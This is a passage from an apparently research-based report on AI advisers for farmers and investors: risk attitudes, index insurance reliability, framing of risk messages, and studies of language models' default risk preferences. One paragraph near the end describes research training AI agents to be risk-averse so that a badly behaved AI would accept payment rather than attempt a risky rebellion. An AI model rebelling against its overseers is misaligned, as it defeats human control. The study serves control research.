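In theory, most households should take a small share of a good gamble. Arzac proves that someone who starts safely above the threshold should always invest at least a little in a risk that is favourable on average, even if ruin would be extremely harmful. His proof assumes the person's existing position is certain. The old method has bad years too, so the result only nearly applies. If falling below 100 units did no special harm, the best share would be all the land for a household with a γ of 1, about three-quarters for a γ of 2 and nearly half for a γ of 3. The ninth is better than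 the old method for any γ up to about 9.

Households should usually adjust the amount of land rather than the dose of fertiliser. Roumasset cites a theoretical result by the economist Gershon Feder that cautious farmers do better by spreading risk across plots or crops than by cutting back on fertiliser.

Some of the rules handle partial adoption badly. Under Arzac's formula, planting half the land with the new method is never best. Any share above a ninth carries the full penalty H, so a household that risks a shortfall might as well convert all its land. But being 17.5 units short is much better than being 40 short. Buchak's rule and conditional value at risk also give all-or-nothing answers if every unit of grain is equally valuable. With r(p) = p⁴, Buchak's rule narrowly favours the old method over converting even a ninth of the land.

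Fixed costs can make a small plot pointless. If the lender charged a flat fee of 2 units, the household could safely convert only a fifteenth of its land, and its average would rise by 0.6 units. Such a plot would mainly be useful for learning how the method does on local soil.

### Adding insurance

The fairly priced policy described earlier made the new method the better choice whatever the household's attitude to risk, and a more expensive policy can do the same. Suppose the policy costs 15 units a year and pays 60 in a bad year. With the new method on all its land, the household has 165 units in a good year and 60 − 15 + 60 = 105 in a bad year, the same as a bad year with the old method. The insurer charges 1.25 times the expected payment of 12 units, so the household's average falls from 156 to 153.

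The insured method is at least as good as the old one in every kind of year, so its chance of yielding at least a given amount is never lower and is higher for some amounts. Economists call this first-degree stochastic dominance. When one option dominates another, the adviser can rank them without γ, r or α.

An adviser should look for dominance before it measures anything, but won't always find it. Neither of the original methods dominates the other, because one does better in a good year and the other does better in a bad year. A weaker test, second-degree dominance, finds options that every risk-averse person would prefer. It can't rank the two methods either. The USDA Economic Research Service cites a study in which this test couldn't rule out nearly half of a set of randomly generated farm plans.

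### When the insurance doesn't pay

Many farm policies are index insurance, which pays according to rainfall or average yields in the area. Like the rain-gauge policies in Ghana, they can fail to pay for a farmer's own loss, and the example household would then have only 45 units.

Such failures are common. *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection* (Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo, 2016) compares local yields over nine years with what 270 products sold in one Indian state would have paid. Yields were below about a third of normal in 148 cases, and in 75 of those the policy would have paid little or nothing. Policies would also have made significant payments in 801 of the 2,282 cases with better yields.

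Suppose the household's policy doesn't pay out in half of all bad years but does pay out in one good year out of eight. It still pays out one year in five, so the price can stay the same.

| Option | Good year | Bad year | Average | CE, γ = 2 | CE, γ = 3 | Chance of falling below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 120 | 105 | 117 | 117 | 116 | 0% |
| New method on a ninth | 127 | 100 | 121 | 120 | 120 | 0% |
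| New method, uninsured | 180 | 60 | 156 | 129 | 112 | 20% |
| New method, reliable policy | 165 | 105 | 153 | 148 | 145 | 0% |
| New method, unreliable policy | 165 or 225 | 105 or 45 | 153 | 127 | 108 | 10% |

A household with a γ of 2 or 3 is worse off with the unreliable policy than uninsured. Yet the policy halves the chance of falling below 100 units, so an adviser using Roy's rule would prefer it to the uninsured method. Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, points out a similar problem for governments. A policy can reduce the expected number of people below the poverty line while making the worst-off people poorer.

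Clarke's main result is that the most risk-averse people should buy none of this insurance, because the premium makes their worst case worse. Somewhat risk-averse people may want a little. For the household with a γ of 3, for example, a policy a third of the size would raise the new method's certainty equivalent from 112 units to 114, although the old method would still be better.

Clarke also tested the idea on weather insurance for maize in an unnamed developing country, using yields from 31 districts between 1999 and 2007. On average, the policies would have paid 29.7 per cent of the maximum claim across all years and 52 per cent in the years with the lowest yields, which is only 1.75 times as much. If the premium is more than 1.75 times the expected payment, a household therefore pays more than it gets back on average even in its worst years. Clarke concludes that nobody who is risk averse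 and maximises expected utility should buy such a policy. He cites estimates that premiums for unsubsidised Indian products are 1.75 to 5.26 times the expected payment. The premium in the household's policy is 1.25 times the expected payment, and at that multiple the best amount of cover for the farmers he modelled was at most 2.7 per cent of their largest possible loss.

An adviser can use this as a test without knowing anyone's γ, given the premium and a record of what the policy would have paid in the area's worst years. *Building Farmer Resilience Through Responsible Insurance* (Aguilar Rocha, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking this before offering a policy to farmers. It found that insurers and donors usually look at averages, such as total claims divided by total premiums, which can look fine even if the policy paid nothing in the year farmers most needed it.

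Farmers can help with the check. In Zambia, the agriculture ministry asked people in about 1,000 villages to rank past years by how bad their losses were. Aguilar Rocha and colleagues report that satellite indices adjusted to fit these rankings performed better than the usual expert-designed ones. The adviser could ask the household and its neighbours to name their worst years, then compare the list with the policy's record.

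The adviser should also ask what caused the losses. Morsink and colleagues describe Angela, a farmer in northern Ghana who insures her maize against low rainfall and borrows to buy better seed and fertiliser. Locusts and floods then destroy the crop. The policy covered only drought, as advertised, so she has lost her harvest and her premium and still owes the loan. An adviser that recommended the loan because she was insured would share the blame.

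Insurers can make these policies more reliable by redrawing the zones in which everyone receives the same payment. Virginia Tech (2026) describes how Ella Kirchner, Elinor Benami and colleagues redrew such zones using over 13,000 yield measurements from Kenyan maize fields. Zones based on growing conditions often matched losses as well as administrative districts did, and sometimes better. In NASA Harvest's *Where to Draw the Line*, Benami warns that a poor match can leave some farmers worse off than without insurance, even when the index correctly measures the area's average.

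BASIS's *Innovations in Index Insurance* describes another remedy, an audit rule for losses that the index misses. Clarke suggests that local groups could at least refund the premium in such cases. The example household would then have 60 units in its worst years instead of 45. Even the most cautious buyer would then have no reason to avoid the insurance, but might still have a reason to avoid the new method because of those 60 units.

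For a household with a γ of 3, the new method with insurance is better than the old one only if the policy fails to pay out in less than about a third of bad years. The Indian products failed to pay out in half of them. If the adviser can't find out how reliable a policy is, it should treat the household as uninsured.

### Acting on uncertain estimates

The adviser will rarely know γ or the threshold exactly, so it should first work out whether the uncertainty affects the recommendation. Farmer Smith should take the job in town if his γ is above about 0.9, so the adviser doesn't need to ask him more questions to find out whether it is 2 or 3. If reliable insurance is available, the example household's γ doesn't matter.

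When the ranking depends on the answer, the adviser should compare how bad each mistake would be. Suppose it can consider only the two original methods, there is no special harm below 100 units, and the household's γ is equally likely to be 2 or 3.

| Recommendation | Loss if γ = 2 | Loss if γ = 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| New method | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Losses are measured in units of guaranteed grain. The new method is the better guess, and would still be unless the adviser were at least 70 per cent sure that γ was 3. Learning which value of γ is right would be worth about 2.5 units a year to the household, easily enough to justify asking a few more questions.

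The harm of a shortfall usually matters much more than γ. Suppose the household values every unit equally, but there is a one-in-three chance that a bad year would make it lose its land, which would be as bad as losing 600 units. Otherwise, a shortfall does no extra harm. The expected harm is 200 units, just above the 195 that would justify refusing, so the adviser should recommend the old method. That advice would be wrong two times out of three, but it is the best the adviser can give without knowing whether the land is at risk. If the adviser asked, it could recommend the new method to the households whose land was safe, for an average gain of 26 units. On these assumptions, one question about the loan agreement is worth about ten times as much as learning the household's γ.

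The two mistakes also differ in how easily the family can correct them. If the adviser wrongly recommends the old method, the family loses 39 units on average and can switch next year. If it wrongly recommends the new one and the first year is bad, the family may have to sell its ox. An adviser that expects to learn more before the next planting season therefore has a good reason to be cautious this year.

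The case for the one-ninth plot is weaker if the adviser is unsure how much the family needs. Suppose the need is equally likely to be anywhere between 90 and 110 units. In a bad year, the chance of going short is then 25 per cent with the old method and 50 per cent with the plot. Since one year in five is bad, the plot doubles the yearly risk of going short from 5 to 10 per cent, in return for about 4 extra units on average. Unless the adviser is confident that 100 units is enough, it should suggest a smaller plot, or wait until the family has a few units in store.

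## Explaining the risk to the user

An adviser that isn't sure how much risk a family will accept can leave the choice to them. It describes what each method would produce in good and bad years, and the family applies its own risk attitude without anyone having to measure it. This works only if the family understands the description and the description doesn't push them towards one method.

### Three ways to describe the new method

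| Form of advice | What the household hears |
|---|---|
| Dose and average | "Use the new seed with the full dose of fertiliser. After repaying the loan you'll have 156 units on average, 39 more than now." |
| Good and bad years | "In four years out of five you'll have 180 units, compared with 120 now. In the fifth you'll have 60, compared with 105." |
| Chance of falling short | "Your family needs 100 units. One year in five, the new method would leave you 40 short. The old one never would." |

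A household with a relative risk aversion (γ) of 3 should keep the old method, but it can't tell this from the average harvest alone. If the adviser gives the harvests for good and bad years, each household can decide for itself by comparing them with what it needs.

The message about falling short does that comparison for the family, so it changes with their circumstances. If they had 40 units in store, the message would be that neither method leaves them short this year, while the harvest figures would stay the same. But the message leaves out the extra 60 units in good years, which makes the new method look worse than it is. It also has to give the size of the shortfall, since two methods can leave a family short equally often but by very different amounts.

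The adviser should therefore give the harvest in each kind of year and the size of any shortfall, which takes about fifty words. It can describe the insured method and the small trial plot in the same way.

Much farm advice is simpler than this. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that reads sensors in farmers' fields. It told a cotton farmer that his soil was too dry and no rain was expected for five days, so he "must water by tomorrow evening". It didn't give the chance that the forecast was wrong. Leaving that out is fine for one watering, because the farmer loses little if it rains after all, but a family could lose its ox if a message about a loan left out the risk.

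Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, argue for giving farmers the odds. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the first rains are a false start and a dry spell will follow. A farmer who lives off the crop may think it too risky to plant, while a neighbour with a secure job may go ahead, so a forecaster who sends only a yes or no can't serve both.

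One proof shows that farmers do better with probabilities than with a single verdict based on them, if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. This is because a farmer can work out the verdict from the probability, but not the other way round. The proof assumes that farmers understand the numbers, which only a trial can check.

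### A trial in Nigeria

In *Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance*, Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether farmers act differently when they learn how much their returns could vary. They randomly divided 99 villages in northern Nigeria, with 792 maize-growing households, into three equal groups. Government farm advisers gave each group different advice before planting in 2017 and again in 2018.

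- **Standard advice:** one fertiliser dose for everybody, with nothing about returns.
- **Tailored advice:** a dose calculated for the farmer's own plot by an app, and the expected return at the current maize price.
- **Tailored advice with a price range:** the same, plus the return at a low, a middle and a high price. The 2017 prices were about $22, $27 and $35 a bag, taken from the prices after earlier harvests.

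The table shows the effects per hectare after two years, compared with standard advice, for the 666 households that still grew maize on the same plot.

| | Standard-advice group at the start | Effect of tailored advice | Effect of tailored advice with a price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser nutrients | 102 kg | +3 kg (possibly chance) | +15 kg |
| Maize harvest | 2.1 tonnes | +0.2 tonnes | +0.4 tonnes |
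| Production costs | $246 | +$27 | +$41 |
| Income after costs | $486 | +$24 (possibly chance) | +$68 |

Farmers who saw the price range used about 15 per cent more fertiliser and earned about 14 per cent more. (Oyinbo and colleagues also quote a 25 per cent rise in fertiliser use, but only for farmers who started below the recommended dose.) These are small changes. The farmers who saw the range had been using 99 kilograms of nutrients per hectare, and the app recommended 247, so an extra 15 kilograms closed only about a tenth of the gap. In the first year, neither kind of tailored advice clearly raised fertiliser use.

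Information about risk led farmers to invest more, perhaps because they had feared worse prices than the low one on the sheet. Oyinbo and colleagues also suggest that advice that includes uncertainty may be more credible. But the high price may have tempted farmers, since it was 31 per cent above the middle price and the low price was only 18 per cent below. The trial can't show which of the three prices mattered.

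The advice also left out the risk of a poor harvest, which matters most to the example household. It covered only prices because the app couldn't use local rainfall records. A family that learned how badly a drought would hurt its harvest might well have invested less. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes farmers who planted less land after a forecast of a shorter growing season than they expected.

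Only households in the wealthier half of the sample clearly increased their fertiliser use. Poorer farmers may have lacked the cash or been unable to bear a loss, and Oyinbo and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. Either way, understanding the risk better doesn't make a family able to survive a bad year.

Personalised advice can help even without information about risk. In an earlier Nigerian trial, reported in *One Size Fits All?*, personalised fertiliser advice alone raised rice farmers' yields by 7 per cent and their profits by 10 per cent.

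### The same test with a chatbot

Two of the same researchers are now testing a more complete explanation of risk, delivered by AI. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a trial with 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages in northern Nigeria. Every household can use an AI chatbot on Telegram, and the researchers randomly assigned 60 villages to each of its four versions.

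One group of farmers gets a basic chatbot that recommends a fertiliser dose and gives a single figure for each expected result. Another gets a risk-aware chatbot that also explains how harvests and prices vary, gives returns for several scenarios, and adjusts its profit guidance for risk. A further group gets the risk-aware chatbot and a short video about risk. The last group gets the risk-aware chatbot and a game in which farmers choose how much to invest in fertiliser, see how the season turns out, and receive real payoffs.

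The trial runs until the end of 2027 and has no results yet. The table sets out what different findings would suggest.

| Finding | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The risk-aware chatbot raises investment | Farmers had expected worse results, or trusted this advice more | Whether poorer households invested more too |
| It lowers investment | The average alone had drawn some farmers into gambles they didn't want | Whether those with the least savings cut back most |
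| Average investment stays the same | Some farmers raised it and others cut it, or few used the information | Whether farmers asked the chatbot about risk |
| Only the video or the game makes a difference | Figures alone aren't enough without practice or prompting | Whether farmers who won the game invested more than those who lost |
| Farmers understand more but invest the same | They lack money or protection, or had already judged the risk correctly | Whether loans or insurance change their minds |

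The check on winners matters because the Indian villagers in Binswanger's study chose riskier gambles after winning earlier ones. If the same happens in Nigeria, the game may make some farmers bolder and others more timid, depending on their luck.

The risk-aware chatbot also combines two things that this report's example household would want to keep separate: a description of good and bad seasons, which leaves the choice to the farmer, and guidance already adjusted for risk, which depends on somebody's view of how much to deduct. A rise or fall in investment could therefore come from either part.

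Profits from one or two seasons won't show whether the explanation helped. If the weather is good, the farmers who invested most will look wise, however much risk they took. Aitken and colleagues show that accurate forecasts can make cautious farmers better off while lowering their expected profits, for example by leading them to buy drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield. They suggest checking whether farmers change their decisions instead. That is a good test only if farmers understood the message, because a badly worded warning that frightened them would change their decisions too. Chamberlin and colleagues plan to measure understanding as well.

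### When users choose the wrong advice

Leaving the choice to users can go badly even when the advice is sound. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen Kenyan business owners an assistant running on GPT-4, a far weaker model than today's. The assistant had no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of it, while those already doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

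The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions they carried out.

Risk could have contributed to the losses, since a struggling shop has little money to spare and one failed idea might leave it unable to buy stock. But taking more risk doesn't in itself lower the average result, and a person who takes good gambles should do better on average, with more variation. A 10 per cent average loss looks more like the result of choosing poor ideas than of taking more risk. The experiment randomised access to advice, not the riskiness of the suggestions, so it can't settle whether risk played a part.

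A farm adviser should offer a few options that suit the household, with the results of each, instead of a long list. Stronger models may give better lists, but the user still has to choose from them.

Results from farming are more encouraging, though few concern generative AI. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) studied a digital advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Farmers with access knew more, followed more of the recommended practices and had modestly higher yields. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (Walters, 2026) reports that AI recommendations did well agronomically in a farm-management competition in Nebraska but still needed economic tools and human oversight.

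Two trials will provide better evidence on chatbots. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate 2025) describes a trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages that runs until March 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) covers 317 more villages and runs until January 2028. Both compare farmers with and without the app, so they won't show which way of explaining risk works best.

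An AI adviser isn't giving a farmer a real choice when it presents something she can't afford as one of her options. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of more than 800 users of five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Half of those who hadn't applied the advice said they couldn't get or afford the supplies. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies armyworm in her maize but recommends a spray she can't pay for.

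An honest description of the risk also has to include the possibility that the advice may be wrong. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* reports that a farmer in China lost his sesame seedlings in 2026 after following a chatbot's incorrect advice on weeds and pests.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the new method doesn't suit the example household's farm and would leave it with only 60 units even in a good year. The chance of a 60-unit result then rises from 20 to 28 per cent, which is enough to make the old method better for a household with a γ of 2.

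### Understanding the odds

A third of the farmers in Collis and colleagues' survey said the information wasn't easy to understand, and those with less schooling had more trouble. The problem is probably worse among farmers in general, because 30 per cent of respondents had a degree or similar qualification. 60 Decibels found that some FarmerChat users thought its answers were too long or complex.

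People can also misunderstand a probability without noticing. In 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow means. Many thought it would rain for 30 per cent of the day, or in 30 per cent of the area.

A farmer who hears of "a 20 per cent chance of a bad harvest" could similarly think he might lose 20 per cent of his crop. That would leave him with 144 units, plenty for his family, when the real danger is a harvest of 60. "One year in five, you'll have only 60 units" is much harder to misread. He might still think that bad years come at regular intervals, so that a drought last year makes him safe this year. The adviser can check by asking what he expects after a bad year, and can explain that the chance is still one in five.

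Users may find risk easier to picture from results in real years than from percentages. *Agri-SAGE* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with a crop simulator and tests maize-growing plans against ten years of weather. The system uses these simulations to look for higher yields, but an adviser could also use them to show a farmer what each plan would have produced each year.

Ten years is a short record, though. If one year in five is bad on average, there is a 38 per cent chance that a ten-year record contains one bad year or none. The adviser should therefore use a longer record where it can, and ask older neighbours about earlier droughts.

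Forecasts have to account for what farmers can already see. In one part of India, a forecast based only on the usual dates would put the chance of the monsoon arriving in the week after 26 June at 9 per cent, because the rains have normally begun by then. If they haven't, the chance is 42 per cent, according to Aitken and colleagues. A farmer who trusted the 9 per cent figure would be worse off than one who ignored the forecast and relied on seeing that the rains hadn't started. The researchers also found that one AI weather model was overconfident until they adjusted its probabilities to match past seasons.

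Their corrected forecasts went to about 38 million Indian farmers by text message in 2025. In the state of Odisha, farmers in some randomly chosen areas also got the forecast by recorded phone call. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a survey of 2,058 farmers there on whether they remembered the forecast, understood it and changed what they planted. Comparing farmers who got the calls with those who got only texts is useful for AI advisers because many farmers would rather listen than read.

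### How wording and order can steer the choice

Even a user who understands the odds may choose differently when the adviser describes them differently. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72 per cent chose it. When the same result was described as 400 people dying, only 22 per cent did.

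An adviser could steer the example household just as easily, using only true statements. The effects in the table are predictions.

| True statement | Probably pushes the household towards |
|---|---|
| "In most years you'll have half as much grain again as now." | The new method |
| "Keeping the old method costs you an average of 39 units a year." | The new method |
| "One year in five, your children won't have enough to eat." | The old method |
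| "Over ten years, you're very likely to have at least one bad harvest." | The old method |

A display that looks neutral can also mislead. The price range in the Nigerian trial used the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which are the levels that a quarter, half and three-quarters of past prices fell below. If an adviser described the new method's harvests this way, it would show 180 units three times and omit the bad-year harvest of 60, because only a fifth of years are bad. Any range for a household near its survival threshold should include the worst result that is at all likely.

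The order of the options also affects what users choose, especially on a phone call, where the listener can't look back at an earlier option. Users may also take the first option as the recommendation. A developer can test for this by randomising the order. If 60 per cent of households chose the new method when they heard it first and 45 per cent when they heard it second, the order would be changing the choice of about 15 households in every hundred.

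No description is completely neutral, but an adviser can describe both methods in the same way. It should give the results of a good year and a bad year for each, in the same units and over the same period, and compare both with what the family needs. For a decision as serious as the loan, it could ask again a few days later, starting with the other method and describing the bad year first. If the family's answer changes, they haven't made up their minds, and the adviser should talk through a bad year with them before it helps with the loan.

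Many users will still ask what the adviser would do. Refusing to answer would be unhelpful, particularly to someone with nobody else to ask. The adviser can give a recommendation and state the assumption behind it, such as "I'd keep the old method, because you told me you couldn't get through a year with 60 units." A farmer who has since filled his store, or whose brother has promised to help, can then see that the advice no longer applies.

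## Checking which risk attitude a model has by default

A farmer might ask an AI adviser which growing method to use without mentioning how he feels about risk. Any recommendation will still reflect some risk attitude, so a developer who never chose one needs to find out which one the model has by default.

Language models have no setting for risk attitude. They write by scoring every possible next word or piece of a word, then picking one at random with a strong bias towards high scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that when a model has to answer with a single letter, A or B, the scores for the two letters work mathematically like utilities in a standard economic model of choice. Training determines the scores, so it also determines a risk attitude, whether or not anyone intended one. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent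 Risk Attitudes* (2026) hypothesizes that these attitudes come from the human decisions described in the training text and from human feedback.

### One model, four verdicts

Researchers test models' risk attitudes with much the same tools they use on people. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) used a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab gives its customers. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to answer as individual investors, and gave each model the seven questions 100 times. GPT-4o had the highest average score for risk tolerance, at 24.7, followed by Gemini at 20.0 and Llama at 19.7. GPT-4o's answers also varied the most, while Gemini's hardly varied.

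Other tests use gambles or portfolios. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) examines GPT-4o's choices between gambles. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between pairs of portfolios, and Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, asked models to recommend portfolios for invented clients. All four studies tested GPT-4o and got very different results.

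| Test | GPT-4o's result | Apparent attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Investor questionnaire | Highest risk score of three models | Fairly bold |
| Choices between gambles | Chose by the average | Risk neutral |
| Choices between two portfolios | Most cautious of five commercial models | Risk averse |
| Advice to ten clients | 0.19 of a step safer than human advisers, on a seven-step scale | Slightly cautious |

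The disagreement is a problem with the tests, so it would affect models newer than GPT-4o too. Only the last test resembles giving advice. The questionnaire measures how a model plays an imaginary investor, and the portfolio test measures a first reaction without any reasoning, because it allows only a one-letter answer.

The portfolio test does allow precise comparisons. Buchanan and Foster assume that a model ranks portfolios by this score:

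score = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected yearly return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation, and β measures dislike of risk. All twelve models were risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and a second returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. The second scores higher if β is below about 0.0066, so Qwen's default β favours the second portfolio and Ministral's favours the first.

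When the two portfolios in the test were identical, most of the models still strongly favoured one of the two labels, so anyone testing a model should run every question with the options in both orders. Adding a third, plainly worse portfolio also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two.

### Which tests predict the advice

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, checked whether such tests predict what a model tells people. They began with 54 models from six companies and dropped 25 that couldn't do the sums reliably or answered too inconsistently. The other 29 answered risk surveys, chose between lotteries, and responded to 508 real dilemmas from 254 people, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Another AI judged which of two responses was riskier.

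Models with bolder survey answers gave riskier advice, but their lottery choices didn't predict their advice, even with stakes of about $1,000. Fish and colleagues had to raise the stakes that high before the models' choices differed much. When the prizes were small, many models calculated the average payouts and picked the higher one. Claude Opus 5's survey answers were fairly favourable to whitewater rafting, but it recommended a certain $30,000 over a 1 per cent chance of $10 million, which averages $100,000.

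Surveys are only a rough guide to what a model will recommend. A model that scored one point higher on the seven-point survey was about 5 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option, and the models' scores differed by at most 1.3 points. The AI judge is another source of error, since its ratings of which response was riskier exactly matched people's ratings only 66 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent by chance.

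The models were slightly more cautious than the 547 people in the study, and the people's survey scores varied more than twice as much as the models' did. No single default could suit such a varied group. A default can also change when a developer releases a new version. Among the 29 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the riskiest advice on these dilemmas and its GPT-5.6 Sol gave the safest. Fish and colleagues later added five newer models, including GPT 6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. These models' survey scores also loosely predicted their advice.

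### Models and human advisers

Baeckström and Matkovskyy compared models with 190 professional advisers from private banks in Western Europe. Each adviser read descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and recommended each client one of seven portfolios, ranging from very safe to very risky. The 2025 draft covered GPT-4o and a small Gemini model, and the published study covers nine models. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) summarises the published results.

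Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did. With the most cautious set-up, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 in 20 years (about 3.2 per cent a year), compared with £230,700 (about 4.3 per cent a year) under the average human recommendation. But some newer models recommended riskier portfolios than the advisers did, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers overall.

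A typical fee of 1 per cent a year would nearly eliminate the human advisers' advantage, reducing their result to £190,300. The study included no fee for the AI.

It is also doubtful that the human recommendations were right. In the draft, advisers who held more shares tended to have real clients who also held more, which suggests that some advisers were passing on their own risk attitudes. The advisers also answered in late 2019 and early 2020, so the draft compares recent models with advice from before the pandemic.

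A model can match the human average and still give bad advice. If portfolio 2 suits one client and portfolio 6 suits another, a model that recommends portfolio 4 to both has the right average but gives each client the wrong portfolio. Something like this happened in the published study, where most of the AI set-ups responded less than the advisers did to differences between clients.

### The same client, different advice

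*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) reports a test of three more recent models, GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model read 1,000 invented investor profiles five times, and each time chose a portfolio with 30, 60 or 90 per cent in shares. The researchers varied nine facts about the investors independently to estimate how much each one mattered. Stated risk tolerance and time horizon mattered most for all three models.

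GPT and Gemini recommended the safest portfolio about half the time, and Claude 28 per cent of the time. All three agreed on 73 per cent of the profiles. Each model gave the same answer all five times for at least 83 per cent of profiles, so the disagreements weren't random.

For some clients, the choice of model matters a lot. For a single 45-year-old man with a $300,000 salary, a moderate risk tolerance and 30 years to invest for retirement, the estimated chance that a model would recommend 90 per cent in shares was 4 per cent for GPT, 17 per cent for Claude and 37 per cent for Gemini. The researchers picked this client because the models were close to switching recommendations, so most differences are smaller. The client's goal also affected the models' advice differently, with Claude recommending more risk for education than for retirement, and GPT and Gemini recommending less.

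### A lifetime of AI advice

One cautious recommendation may cost a person little, but the effects add up if they follow the same adviser for decades. To estimate the combined effect, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked about 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send a chatbot about spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89, with realistic variation in pay, job losses and market returns. Each year, every simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a survey message from someone in similar circumstances, with the figures changed to match their own, and followed the advice.

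The researchers compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how to spread spending over a lifetime, and much of the advice agreed with it. Over 99 per cent of the simulated people came to own shares, while a third of the real respondents owned none. The simulated people held an average of about 65 per cent in shares, and this proportion fell after age 45. Almost everyone had substantial savings by 30.

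The advice fitted the theory less well after people retired or lost their jobs. For most retired people, the advice was to withdraw no more than 4 per cent of their savings a year, a popular rule of thumb that left them spending less than they could afford. When people lost their jobs and about half their income, their spending also fell by about half, even if they had plenty of savings. In the theory, people draw on savings to keep their spending nearly steady.

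The model often may not have known about those savings. Only 34 per cent of respondents mentioned any dollar amounts when they described their finances, and the simulation could update a figure only if the respondent had included it. When Choukhmane and colleagues replaced people's messages with a detailed professional prompt that listed all their accounts, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered faster. An adviser that asks about savings could provide much of this benefit without users having to write such a prompt themselves.

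Choukhmane and colleagues also estimated the relative risk aversion (γ) that would best explain the advice. It was 5.2 for GPT-5.2 and 5.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. The professional prompt improved the advice about spending but hardly changed how cautious it was, with an estimate of 4.7 for GPT-5.2.

The advice also depended on the gender of the person who wrote the message. Simulated people who used only women's messages held 3.5 percentage points less in risky assets and had about 4 per cent less wealth at 60 than those who used only men's. To find out why, the researchers added a random label, such as "I am a man", to messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the difference in the recommended share of risky assets came from what men and women wrote, and one-third from the label alone.

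In the test of investor profiles, GPT 5.5 showed no detectable gender effect, and Claude recommended slightly more risk to women. Every profile stated the client's risk tolerance, income and time horizon, so the models may have had less to guess from gender. If so, an adviser can reduce gender bias by asking for the facts it would otherwise infer.

Messages from people with low financial literacy also led to less investment in risky assets. People who had never used AI for financial advice ended up with nearly 6 per cent less wealth at 60, mainly because the model advised them to save less.

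### How training changes the attitude

A developer that dislikes its model's default can train the model to have a different one. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a nearly risk-neutral β of 0.0001 and a more cautious β of 0.0045. On new portfolios, the trained models had β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster report that both targets fall within the 95 per cent confidence intervals. Their standard errors contradict this, but the differences are too small to matter. The training also removed nearly all of the model's bias when choosing between identical options.

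*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that further training changed risk preferences more reliably than instructions or examples in the prompt. It also compares models at different stages of training. Models trained to follow instructions behaved consistently with some standard utility formulas. The formulas fitted less well for models without that training and for models trained on human ratings of their answers, so a single γ may describe those models poorly.

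Training for another purpose could also affect the advice a model gives. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make AI agents cautious about their own resources. They reasoned that a badly behaved but cautious AI would accept a modest payment to cooperate rather than attempt a risky rebellion. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character, gave it to one copy of a model, and trained a second copy to respond the same way without seeing the description. This worked much better on Google's Gemma models than on Alibaba's Qwen models.

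The target was a fixed dislike of risk in dollars, whatever the stakes. Such an agent prefers a certain $40 to a coin flip for $100, but takes a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a certain $5. It becomes very cautious at higher stakes. An 80 per cent chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise, is worth the same to it as a certain $161 under the formula that Dhoot and colleagues used.

Training an AI to be this cautious may be good if it might misbehave, but the same caution would be terrible for somebody's pension. In the Gemma models, the training carried over weakly to choices about a user's money. A developer who trains this kind of caution should check that the model doesn't apply it to the people it advises.

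### How far personas and instructions move it

Changing the prompt takes less work than training. When Cho and colleagues replaced "individual investor" in their prompt with more specific descriptions, the average risk scores changed a lot.

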